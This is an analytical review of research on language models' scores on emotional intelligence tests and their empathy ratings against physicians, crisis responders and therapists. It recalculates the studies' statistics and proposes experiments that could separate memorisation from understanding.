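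α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σvᵢ/V)

Here k is the number of questions, vᵢ is the variance of people's scores on question i, and V is the variance of their total scores. The students' scores have a standard deviation of 0.07, or about 3.1 points over 44 questions, so V is about 9.5. With an alpha of 0.68, the average vᵢ is about 0.07.

If a share p of people answer a right-or-wrong question correctly, the variance of their scores on it is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when half of them succeed and drops to 0.07 only when more than 90% or fewer than 10% do. An average score of 0.52 with a variance of 0.07 would therefore require a test made up almost entirely of very easy and very hard questions. The same calculation gives ordinary values for the short STEM (0.19) and the full STEU (0.22). Weighted scoring is a much better explanation for the 0.07.

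Weighted scoring would greatly reduce the most striking result in the study, the models' lead of 3.7 standard deviations on the STEM. Answering 78% of the questions correctly would earn about 0.57 (0.78 × 0.73), plus some partial credit for the wrong answers, or roughly 0.6 in total. The lead would then be a little over one standard deviation. This estimate is approximate because it assumes that the models' correct answers are spread evenly over the questions.

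### Sixty runs of six models

Schlegel and colleagues report an effect size of 4.08 for the STEM, having treated the models' 60 runs as 60 test-takers. With averages of 0.78 and 0.52 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07, the pooled spread is

s = √[(59 × 0.05² + 111 × 0.07²)/170] = 0.064

and dividing the gap of 0.26 by the unrounded value of s gives 4.08.

The 60 runs came from six models tested ten times each, which is more like giving six students the test ten times each than testing 60 students independently. On each of two tests, DeepSeek V3 got the same score, to two decimal places, in all ten runs. The models' spread of 0.05 therefore reflects small differences between the six models and random variation in their answers, whereas the students' spread of 0.07 reflects differences between people.

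Pooling the models' and students' spreads makes the effect size depend on how many times the researchers run each model. If they had run each one 1,000 times and found the same averages and spreads, *d* would have risen to about 5.2, although nobody would have learned anything new about the models' ability. The lead of 3.7 given earlier uses only the students' spread, so it doesn't depend on the number of runs.

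The repeated runs distort the significance test much more than the effect size. The published *t* statistic, which compares the gap with the variation expected by chance, is 25.5. Counting each model once, with its average score, reduces it to about 9. A value that large is still very unlikely to be due to chance, so the finding holds, apart from the doubt about the students' 0.52. But the six models are not a random sample from any population, and they tended to get the same questions right, so the result describes only those six products, which were available in the winter of 2024–25.

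### GPT-4 as a writer of test questions

A model can show knowledge of emotions by answering multiple-choice questions, but writing good ones is arguably harder because each needs a believable situation, a defensible answer and wrong answers that tempt some people. Schlegel and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT-4 to write a new version of each test. It had just taken the originals, and the researchers gave it the correct answers to the questions it had missed. They refined their instructions until the output had the required format, such as the right mix of strategies among the options. ChatGPT-4 produced 105 new scenarios in total.

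As a check on whether the model had merely reworded the originals, 434 people rated the similarity of 3,174 pairs of old and new scenarios on a seven-point scale. For 88% of the new scenarios, no original received an average similarity rating of 5 or higher. The other 12% included one about Susan, who is anxious about flying and has an upcoming trip, much like Martina in the original STEM.

Each of the 467 online participants then took the original and new versions of one test. Overall difficulty was equivalent, with average scores of 0.62 on the original versions and 0.63 on the new ones, but only because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out.

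| Test | Average on original | Average on GPT-4's version | Correlation between people's two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM (short form) | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| STEU (short form) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Blends | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Regulation | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Management | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The STEU was the only test whose original and GPT-4 versions were about equally hard. Nearly everyone did well on GPT-4's version of the STEM, which makes it a poor way to tell people apart. On several questions in its version of Blends, very few participants chose the answer GPT-4 had marked as correct. Those questions may be difficult, or GPT-4 may have marked the wrong answer, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

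The average correlation of 0.46 between old and new versions is stronger than it may look, because people answer the questions on these tests rather inconsistently, which limits how closely any two versions can agree. For Blends, the internal consistency of the two versions (alphas of 0.57 and 0.43) implies a maximum correlation of about 0.50. The new versions also correlated more strongly with their originals than the originals did with a different emotional intelligence test (0.32).

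The two sets were close on other measures. Participants rated GPT-4's questions as slightly more realistic and about equally clear, but sorted them into fewer groups by content, so the new questions were less varied. Scores on the new versions also correlated somewhat less strongly with vocabulary (0.14 compared with 0.24) and with the other emotional intelligence test (0.24 compared with 0.32), though neither difference was statistically significant.

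I think this is fairly good evidence against the simplest form of the contamination objection. A model that had only stored the published answers could not have written dozens of unfamiliar situations with answer keys that most people's answers broadly supported. It is much weaker evidence against the objection about textbook knowledge, because GPT-4 was given the original questions and corrected answers, and someone who knew the rules could write new questions by inventing examples of them. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can write a first draft of a test but cannot replace testing it on people.

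Giving the new questions to the other five models would have been a useful test for contamination, because human scores on the same questions were available, but the study does not report such a comparison. The questions are now public, so they are less useful for testing models trained since 2025.

### Altered theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. Research on it gave early evidence that a model could pass a familiar test and fail a slightly changed one. In a standard task, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate.

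In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman altered stories that test whether a model can infer what someone believes. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled as chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she believed it held chocolate. It also failed when the story stated that Sam could not read the label. The model seems to have responded to the familiar outline of the story and missed the fact that changed the answer. Schlegel and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt that models would do as well on emotional problems less structured than those in their tests.

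Newer models did better. In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave credit for a task only if the model also solved closely matched stories in which the character knew the truth, and reversed versions of all the stories. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-old children. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so the failures Ullman found are not a good guide to what current models can do. Altering the stories is still a useful method, but it needs new alterations because models can now learn from the published ones too.

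STEU scores fell when Fang and colleagues added irrelevant user profiles. This suggests a related weakness, although they did not change the questions themselves.

### Does a human test measure the same thing in a model?

Even if the items were new, the human comparison fair and the statistics sound, a high score might mean something different in a model than in a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare testing AI this way with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

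Their objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. Psychologists establish it for a particular population by giving the test to many people and checking that the answers vary together as the theory predicts. A simple version of the statistical model is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's score on question i, and ξ is the trait the test is meant to measure. λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects that trait, αᵢ is a baseline for the question (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha), and εᵢ is noise.

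Comparing two groups requires a property called measurement invariance. Test-takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores, y is a level of the trait and g is the group. On the STEU, this would mean that a person and a model who understood emotions equally well would be equally likely to say that Alfonso feels relief. If the models' answers depended mainly on how often a phrase appeared in their training data, λᵢ would differ between the groups, and the same score would no longer indicate the same level of understanding.

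Checking this requires answers from many separate test-takers, and researchers have not agreed on what counts as one. It could be a model, a model playing a particular character, or the whole distribution of answers a model might give. Sühr and colleagues mention a public ranking of about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from the same few originals. Schlegel and colleagues had the same problem when they counted 60 runs as 60 test-takers.

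The evidence that human tests fail on models comes mostly from questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that personality tests were not valid for the models it examined, which tended to agree with statements whatever their content. Personality questionnaires include statements with opposite meanings, so a model that gives the same answer to all of them can get an average score that looks human. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality. Sühr and colleagues report that the models' rankings on such tests did not match their behaviour in practical tasks.

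These findings are a weaker objection to tests with right and wrong answers. A habit of agreeing cannot explain why the models scored so far above chance on the five emotional intelligence tests. The models must be detecting something in the questions that distinguishes the answers scored as correct from the others.

The best reply to Sühr and colleagues is to make a smaller claim. Schlegel and colleagues mostly do this when they write that models give responses "consistent with accurate knowledge" of emotions. This describes the answers without assuming that a human-like trait produced them. Sühr and colleagues accept that a test can usefully rank models against one another, at least when the models learned from the same data, but they deny that we can expect a gap between models and people on one task to hold on another.

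I think the smaller claim holds, but the evidence does not support the larger claim that models are more emotionally intelligent than the average person. Schlegel and colleagues tested no interactions, so they go beyond their data when they suggest that models can reliably deliver top performance in every interaction.

Experiments could resolve part of this disagreement. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* accepts that human tests could be informative in areas where models behave enough like people, if researchers show the similarity separately for each area. For emotional intelligence, researchers could check whether models that score higher on the tests also do better at other emotional tasks. They would have to adjust for general capability, because larger models with more training tend to do better at almost everything.

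### How to separate the explanations

A better experiment to distinguish understanding from test-taking skill would use new questions and an answer key that the researchers keep off the internet. Each question would have two variants. One would change the names, wording and order of the options but keep the same answer. The other would change a single fact that changes the answer. For instance, the unpleasant supervisor who leaves might be the only person willing to support Alfonso's visa application, which would make fear a better answer than relief.

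| If the scores come mainly from | New questions | Reworded, same answer | One fact changed, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | Much lower than on published questions | Lower than on the published wording | Models often give the old answer |
| Textbook rules | About the same as on published questions | Little change | Models fail when the new fact overrides the usual rule |
| Reasoning about the situation | About the same as on published questions | Little change | Models usually switch to the new answer |

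The experiment should include both the published questions and new ones, with reworded and altered variants of both, so that researchers can see any drop in scores. The new questions would have to be as hard for people as the published ones, which requires a pilot study. Sühr and colleagues also note that researchers testing models, unlike psychologists testing people, can give the same model a question with the options in different orders, or train several models on the same practice material before the test so that none has a head start.

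Human participants should answer the same questions as the models, in the same period and with the same instructions and scoring. The sample should include adults from the general population and some counsellors or therapists, because outscoring undergraduates is weak evidence of how a model compares with a professional. The analysis should count each model once, however many times it runs, and report what share of each human group each model outscored.

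## Are chatbot replies rated more empathetic than physicians' replies?

Readers who don't know who wrote a reply usually rate chatbots' answers to patients as more empathetic than answers from physicians and other health workers. In the largest review of this research, 13 of the 15 studies found an advantage for AI. The gap ranges from about two standard deviations to almost nothing, and in one study dermatologists scored much higher than AI. In all 15 studies, the raters judged replies meant for someone else.

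### ChatGPT and physicians on a Reddit forum

The best-known comparison is by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They randomly selected 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. Moderators check the volunteers' credentials, and the sample included only exchanges from October 2022 in which a verified physician had replied. In December 2022, the researchers entered each question into a new session of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5.

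The evaluators were health professionals in fields such as paediatrics, oncology and internal medicine, and three of them judged each exchange. They saw the question followed by both replies, with the replies in random order and phrases that would have identified the chatbot removed. They chose the better reply, then rated each one from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided". The percentages in the table use the average of the three ratings for each reply.

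| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average empathy rating | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Replies averaging 4 or more for empathy | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Replies averaging below 3 for empathy | 14.9% | 80.5% |
| Average quality rating | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Replies averaging 4 or more for quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Average length in words | 211 | 52 |

The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements. About 88 of ChatGPT's 195 replies averaged at least 4 ("empathetic") on the empathy scale, compared with nine of the physicians', which Ayers and colleagues report as a 9.8-fold difference. The ratio depends heavily on the cut-off. About 85% of ChatGPT's replies and 20% of the physicians' averaged at least 3 ("moderately empathetic"), a ratio of a little over four.

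In one exchange, a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs, such as vomiting and confusion, and told the runner to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. ChatGPT's much longer reply explained concussion, gave a similar list and advised rest. The three evaluators rated the physician's information slightly higher (4.67 against 4.33) but ChatGPT's empathy much higher (4.67 against 2.33), and all preferred ChatGPT's reply.

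The evaluators were coauthors of the paper. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the ratings, even though the evaluators didn't know who had written each reply. ChatGPT's replies were on average four times as long as the physicians', and readers may have taken length for empathy. The evaluators did not check accuracy separately. The physicians were answering strangers whose medical records they could not see.

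Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, avoided using coauthors as raters by recruiting 1,454 adults in the United States through online platforms to rate replies from 65 of the same exchanges. Each participant read one question and one reply, and rated the reply while imagining that they had asked the question. The researchers told each participant, sometimes falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply.

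ChatGPT's replies again received higher empathy ratings, but the gap shrank from 1.50 points to 0.65 (3.25 against 2.60). The paper reports an effect size of 0.56, calculated from the differences within each pair of replies. Dividing the gap by the pooled standard deviation, as most research on this topic does, gives 0.83 for the new ratings and 1.91 for the original ones. The gap may have narrowed because the new raters were lay people with no stake in the result, and because none of them saw a short reply beside a long one. Seeing the two together may have sharpened the contrast for the clinicians in the original study.

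### The pooled result

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, searched for every study up to November 2024 that compared the empathy of language models' and health workers' replies to questions from real patients. They found 15. Thirteen reported significantly higher empathy for at least one model, and the other two, both in dermatology, favoured the human replies.

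Thirteen studies, a slightly different set, had data that could be pooled in a meta-analysis. The standardised mean difference (SMD) was 0.87 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This corresponds to a 73% chance that a random AI reply outscores a random human one, calculated as Φ(0.87/√2). Howcroft and colleagues also describe the gap as roughly two points on a ten-point scale, which assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

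An average is only as informative as the studies are alike, and these studies were very unlike one another. The usual measure of this is I², the share of the variation between results that chance cannot account for:

I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q

Here k is the number of studies. Q adds up each study's squared distance from the weighted average, after dividing it by the study's squared standard error. If all 13 studies estimated the same gap, Q would be around 12. The published effect sizes give a Q of about 386, so I² is 97%.

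I² does not say how large the differences between studies are. For that, the useful figure is τ, the standard deviation of the true gap from one study to the next, which comes to about 0.57 by the usual method. With it one can estimate where the true gap in a new study of the same general kind would probably lie:

0.87 ± 2.20 × √(τ² + SE²) = 0.87 ± 2.20 × √(0.326 + 0.028) = 0.87 ± 1.31

SE is the standard error of the pooled average, and 2.20 is the multiplier for 95% coverage with 13 studies. The range runs from −0.4 to 2.2, so it would not be very surprising if the next hospital to run such a comparison found a modest advantage for the human writers. The confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20 is narrower because it describes the average over many studies, not the result of a single new one.

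### How the result depends on the design

The table lists the 13 pooled results, with the chance that an AI reply outscores a human one.

| Questions | Human writers | Raters | Model | SMD | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complaints | Patient relations officers | Lay people and health workers | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| General health, Reddit | Physicians | Health workers | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
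| General health, website | Expert panel of physicians | Patients and physicians | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
| Blood test results, Reddit | Physicians | Health workers | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
| Thyroid conditions | Surgeons | Patients and surgeons | GPT-4 | 1.42 | 84% |
| Mental health, Reddit | Licensed professionals | Psychology student and intern | GPT-4 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Breast reconstruction | Surgeons and other clinicians | Medical students | GPT-4 | 0.83 | 72% |
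| Autism, Chinese website | Physicians | Health workers | GPT-4 | 0.80 | 71% |
| Hospital reception desk | Reception nurses | Lay people and health workers | GPT-3.5, supervised | 0.79 | 71% |
| Internal medicine messages | Physicians, nurses and staff | Primary care physicians | GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | Patients and rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | Patients | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
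| Dermatology messages | Dermatologists | Lay people and physicians | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

The five studies that took their questions from public websites have a simple average of 1.3, while the other eight average 0.6. People replying to strangers online have no history with them and no duty to write again, so public forums may show human writers at their least attentive. With so few studies, the difference could also be an accident of which topics and models fell in each group.

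Nearly all the studies measured empathy with a scale made up for the purpose, usually a single question scored from 1 to 5. The exception, *ChatGPT vs. neurologists* (Maida and colleagues, 2024), used the Consultation and Relational Empathy scale, a validated questionnaire with ten items on matters such as listening and understanding, scored from 10 to 50 in total. A group of neurologists and ChatGPT each answered four frequently asked questions about multiple sclerosis, and 1,133 people with the disease rated the answers without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher, which converts to an SMD of 0.15. Satisfaction with the answers did not differ.

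Besides using a proper scale, this study differed from most of the others in having patients as raters, only four questions, and human answers that came from a group. Any of these could have reduced the gap, so the study doesn't show that a proper scale makes the advantage vanish. It had by far the most raters but contributes only about 9% of the pooled average, because the standard method gives studies nearly equal weight when they disagree this much. The small dermatology study contributes 7%.

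Ratings also depended on who gave them, though in no consistent direction. In the lupus study, people with the disease rated ChatGPT's English answers 1.32 points higher than the rheumatologists' on a scale from 0 to 10. For the Chinese answers, the difference was 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The rheumatologists who acted as raters clearly preferred ChatGPT's answers only in Chinese.

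Clinicians were replying to their own patients, with access to the records, in only two of the 15 studies, and those two had opposite results. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) favoured AI. It used private messages to three internal medicine practices at NYU Langone Health in New York. GPT-4 drafted replies inside the electronic records system, with some patient details supplied automatically, and 16 primary care physicians compared these drafts with the replies staff had sent.

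The physicians first said whether they would rather use a reply as a draft than start from a blank page. If so, they picked their reasons from a list that included empathy. They picked empathy for 32 of 86 usable AI drafts (37%) and 13 of 79 usable human replies (16%), and Howcroft and colleagues converted those shares into the SMD of 0.48. This measure is indirect because it ignores replies that the physicians found unusable. The physicians also agreed very little with one another on the study's main questions, with coefficients of 0.01 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement.

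The choice of messages may also have helped the model, because it excluded those for which knowing the patient would have mattered most. While preparing their second, larger survey, Small and colleagues discarded 146 of the 464 messages they reviewed because outside raters could not have judged the replies without information such as laboratory values.

No study in the review asked the patients who had sent the questions what they thought of the replies. In the only randomised trial, patients at a hospital's outpatient reception in China spoke to a supervised GPT-3.5 system and heard its answers, but observers rated its empathy from transcripts. Howcroft and colleagues point out that health workers and patients have given different empathy ratings in other research, so patients' own ratings could change the result.

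Contamination is a smaller problem here than in the emotional intelligence tests. Six of the studies used material from public forums, and some of it may have been in the models' training data. But open questions have no answer key to memorise, and a model that copied the physicians' replies would have received similarly low empathy scores.

### The two dermatology studies

The −0.99 comes from a study by Reynolds and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) questions that patients had sent to their dermatologists. Ten reviewers then compared its replies with the dermatologists' own without knowing the source, according to *Advancing Psoriasis Care through Artificial Intelligence*. The physician reviewers rated the dermatologists as significantly more empathetic. The other reviewers also favored the dermatologists, but the difference was not statistically significant.

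In the second study, Li and colleagues had coders count expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in chat transcripts, rather than collecting ratings. Dermatologists used more of these in total than Med-PaLM 2, a model designed to answer medical questions, although the model expressed compassion more often. Nobody had instructed the model to use empathic language. Howcroft and colleagues note that Li and colleagues do not mention hiding the source from the coders.

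Skin disease probably doesn't explain the two studies' results. The studies measured different things with different models, and neither used GPT-4, which beat the human writers in all nine of its pooled comparisons. Older models can't be the whole reason, though, because GPT-3.5 did very well against the physicians on Reddit. The dermatologists in the first study were writing to people they had treated, which may have made their replies more empathetic. But the clinicians and staff at NYU were also writing to people they had treated, and their replies scored lower than the chatbot's.

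### A second review

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reached a similar conclusion from studies published up to March 2025. It covers ten studies and pools four of them, giving an SMD of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60) with an I² of 73%. It found no randomised trials of how language models affect communication between physicians and patients.

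This confirmation is much less independent than it appears, because three of the four pooled studies (on general health questions, multiple sclerosis and autism) are also in the earlier meta-analysis. The fourth, by Yan and colleagues, compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists on questions about inflammatory bowel disease and found nearly equal empathy ratings (3.98 and 3.95).

The figure of 1.02 is also hard to reproduce. Howcroft and colleagues calculated SMDs of 1.44, 0.15 and 0.80 for the three shared studies. The fourth study's value is near zero, so the average is about 0.6, and reaching 1.02 would require giving the first study most of the weight. The two reviews must have converted the same results differently. The 2026 review had to fill in missing measures of spread for some studies, so the earlier estimate is safer to use.

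In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He and colleagues, 2024), one of the studies in the review, evaluators gave an empathy score of at least 4 out of 5 to 62% of ChatGPT's answers about autism, compared with 44% of the physicians' answers and 36% of those from ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model. The physicians' 44% is far higher than the 4.6% for physicians on Reddit, which suggests that the size of the gap depends a great deal on which physicians the researchers choose. Although ChatGPT scored higher on empathy, the evaluators preferred the physicians' answers overall, choosing them 47% of the time against 35% for ChatGPT, and rated them as slightly more useful.

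Another study in both reviews shows a risk in relying on patients' ratings, which don't measure whether advice is safe. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster and colleagues, 2024), patients rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathetic and more useful than those of an expert panel. Physicians thought a small number of ChatGPT's answers were potentially harmful, but according to the 2026 review, patients could not tell which ones these were and rated them highly too. The human experts gave more potentially harmful answers than ChatGPT did, so the same risk applies to ratings of their answers.

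### Do working conditions explain the gap?

Jeremy Howick, who co-wrote the 2025 meta-analysis and directs a centre for empathic healthcare at the University of Leicester, doubts that its results reveal much about how empathetic physicians can be. In *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (Howick, 2025), he argues that health systems have taken away the conditions that empathy needs. Doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records and have to follow fixed protocols. At least a third of general practitioners report burnout, which makes it harder to respond to other people's distress. Chatbots have none of these burdens, so in his view the studies measure physicians' exhaustion more than their capacity for empathy.

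The article overstates the evidence in two places. Howick writes that the raters used validated tools, but his own review found that 14 of the 15 studies did not. He also describes AI as more empathetic "87% of the time", but 87% is the share of studies that favoured AI. The corresponding figure for individual replies is 73%. Neither error affects the argument about working conditions.

Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients' messages to clinicians rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, while office visits also increased. Ayers and colleagues cite an estimate that each message adds 2.3 minutes of work in the records system.

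The physicians' replies themselves show signs of haste. Ruben and colleagues asked trained assistants to score the Reddit replies on 13 qualities, without telling them who had written the replies or that AI was involved. The largest difference was in how hurried or rushed the replies seemed, with physicians' replies averaging 2.42 on a three-point scale and ChatGPT's averaging 1.11. At NYU, the reviewing physicians criticised the tone of 18 of the 40 human replies that scored poorly for communication, sometimes mentioning rudeness. They criticised the tone of only three of the 27 poorly scoring AI drafts.

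If physicians' replies rate lower because physicians are short of time, those who spend more time on a reply should do better. Ayers and colleagues found some support for this. Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply 79% of the time overall, 71% when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and 62% when it was among the longest quarter. But the physicians chose how much to write, and those who wrote more may have been more caring to begin with or may have picked questions that interested them. A reply also needed only about 62 words to be in the longest quarter, so most of these replies were still much shorter than ChatGPT's.

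A better test is to ask physicians to write replies specifically for a study. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) did this at a Japanese university hospital in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*. They wrote three scenarios about dying patients in intensive care and 15 questions that a patient or relative might ask. Board-certified intensivists with more than ten years' experience answered the questions, with instructions to be clear and empathetic. GPT-5 answered the same questions with a prompt that also asked for empathy. For a third set of replies, other intensivists revised GPT-5's drafts. Fifteen physicians, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside healthcare rated the replies without knowing how each had been produced.

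| Median score from physicians and nurses | Physician alone | GPT-5 alone | Physician revising GPT-5's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Medical validity | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The physicians and GPT-5 tied on empathy, and raters from outside healthcare also found no significant difference. This is what we would expect if the working-conditions argument is right. The multiple sclerosis study fits the argument too. In that study, a group of neurologists answered four set questions, which is very different from volunteering on Reddit, and the gap was only 0.15.

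Neither study settles the question. Kokita and colleagues had only seven response authors, individual raters disagreed a good deal, and the comparison between physicians and GPT-5 changed with the statistical method. More importantly, the intensivists, unlike the physicians in other studies, were doing a writing task instead of answering an inbox, were explicitly told to be empathetic, and wrote about a subject that calls for gentleness. The instruction alone might explain the tie. In the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, nobody told the chatbots to emphasise empathy, so those studies compared the models' usual manner with the physicians' usual manner.

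A shortage of clinical time cannot explain the largest gap in the meta-analysis, where GPT-4 outscored patient relations officers by 2.08 standard deviations. Answering complaints is part of these officers' job. They may have been overworked too, or wary of admitting fault on behalf of a hospital.

Working conditions probably explain a substantial part of the gap in empathy ratings between chatbots and physicians, though no experiment has yet measured how much. Researchers could find out by giving the same physicians two minutes for some replies and 15 for others, with and without an instruction to be empathetic. The cause of the gap may matter less to patients, since someone who writes to a busy clinic gets the reply the doctor had time to write.

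### AI drafts in real patient messages

In the intensive care study, physicians who revised a draft from GPT-5 scored highest. Kokita and colleagues caution that revising itself might explain the benefit, since the physicians who worked alone had no draft to improve. Many clinics already use a similar arrangement, in which software drafts a reply to a patient's message and a clinician edits it, sends it or ignores it.

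In two live pilots, clinicians and other staff used only about a fifth of the replies that AI drafted for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024, and they used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after staff improved the prompts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received one, which gave people more to read. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes another pilot, in which 162 clinicians and other staff used about 20% of drafts. They spent as long as before on reading and writing messages, but reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload. They complained about the drafts' tone as well as their relevance and accuracy, so a tone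 that scores well in rating studies does not always satisfy the person who has to sign the message.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of them simulations. In the live pilots, clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. Raters in most empathy studies judged unedited text, which these patients rarely received.

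AI drafts might also relieve the conditions that Howick blames if they freed up time, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarises a retrospective study in which clinicians who had the drafting tool did no less work after hours.

These live studies have mainly measured how many drafts clinicians use, how long they take and how tired they feel. The closest evidence from patients is a survey by Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. They showed sample messages to 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system. Respondents were more satisfied with the AI-written replies, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, although telling them about the AI reduced their satisfaction.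 More than 75% were satisfied whoever the author was. But the messages were not about the respondents' own health, and people may judge a reply differently when they are waiting for a test result.

Two studies from 2026 do not include patients' own ratings of the replies. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated AI replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. Two systems managed by a hospital scored higher than the drafting tool from Epic, the electronic records company, especially on completeness and empathy. High empathy ratings for one AI system therefore do not apply to every product a clinic might buy. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study, examined how much correction such drafts need. The researchers left patients' ratings to a future study, according to Patient Care Online (2026).

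## Do models outscore other helpers, and does the advantage survive when people know the source?

Language models also get higher empathy ratings than trained crisis volunteers and therapists. Their lead usually shrinks when readers know which replies an AI wrote, but in most experiments some of it remains. In *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) describe "two dueling effects and a paradox". People rate AI-written text as more empathetic than human-written text, but they rate the same text lower if they believe an AI wrote it. The paradox is that they still tend to ask for a human's reply.

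### Crisis responders and therapists

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared GPT-4 with two groups of people. Ten online workers replied to ten short personal accounts, five happy and five unhappy, and the five writers judges picked as most compassionate formed the first group. The second group was five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, trained to take crisis calls.

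Across four experiments, 556 participants read these accounts, each with one human reply and one AI reply. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply reflected the writer's emotional state, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was (reverse-scored). In the first experiment, which hid the source, GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 and the selected online workers' replies averaged 3.50 (*d* = 0.73). Against the crisis responders, GPT-4 led by 0.83 points when the source was hidden, and participants preferred its reply 74% of the time. In every experiment, the lead was larger for unhappy accounts than for happy ones.

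The crisis responders scored no higher than the selected online workers, despite their training. They normally help people over the telephone, where they can ask questions and respond to the answers, and writing one reply to an invented account uses little of that skill. Five volunteers are also a small sample of crisis responders.

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, gave the humans a better chance. They recruited 13 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and told them they would compete with ChatGPT. Each expert wrote replies to nine of 18 scenes from couple therapy, and their colleagues voted for the best reply to each scene. The researchers picked ChatGPT's best replies in a similar way. For each scene, 830 adults in the United States then read either the therapist's or ChatGPT's reply and rated it on five seven-point questions, such as whether it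 was caring and understanding.

ChatGPT's replies averaged a total score of 27.7 on a scale of 5 to 35, and the therapists' averaged 26.1, a gap of about a third of a point per question. Hatch and colleagues report an effect size of 1.63, which makes the difference sound much larger than it was. They give a standard deviation of about 0.8 with these averages, but their statistical model predicts one of about 3.1 for ratings of one type of reply. With the larger figure, the gap is about half a standard deviation. ChatGPT's instructions also defined in detail the qualities that the raters would score, which may have helped it.

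Ong and colleagues' review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, also concludes that AI-written language gets higher empathy ratings than language written by people. To support the review, they pooled several recent papers in *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* (2026).

### The same reply under a different label

To separate the effect of the label from differences in wording, researchers tell some people the wrong source. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) did this in an early experiment with Microsoft's Bing Chat, reported in *AI can help people feel heard*. Participants described a complex situation they were facing and received a reply from either Bing Chat or a person, with a label that was sometimes false. They then rated the reply to their own problem, rather than one written for someone else.

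Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard and understood, and more connected to the responder, than human replies did. Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered these ratings, whether Bing Chat or a person had written it. When the labels were true, the two effects cancelled out, and recipients felt equally heard by Bing Chat and by people.

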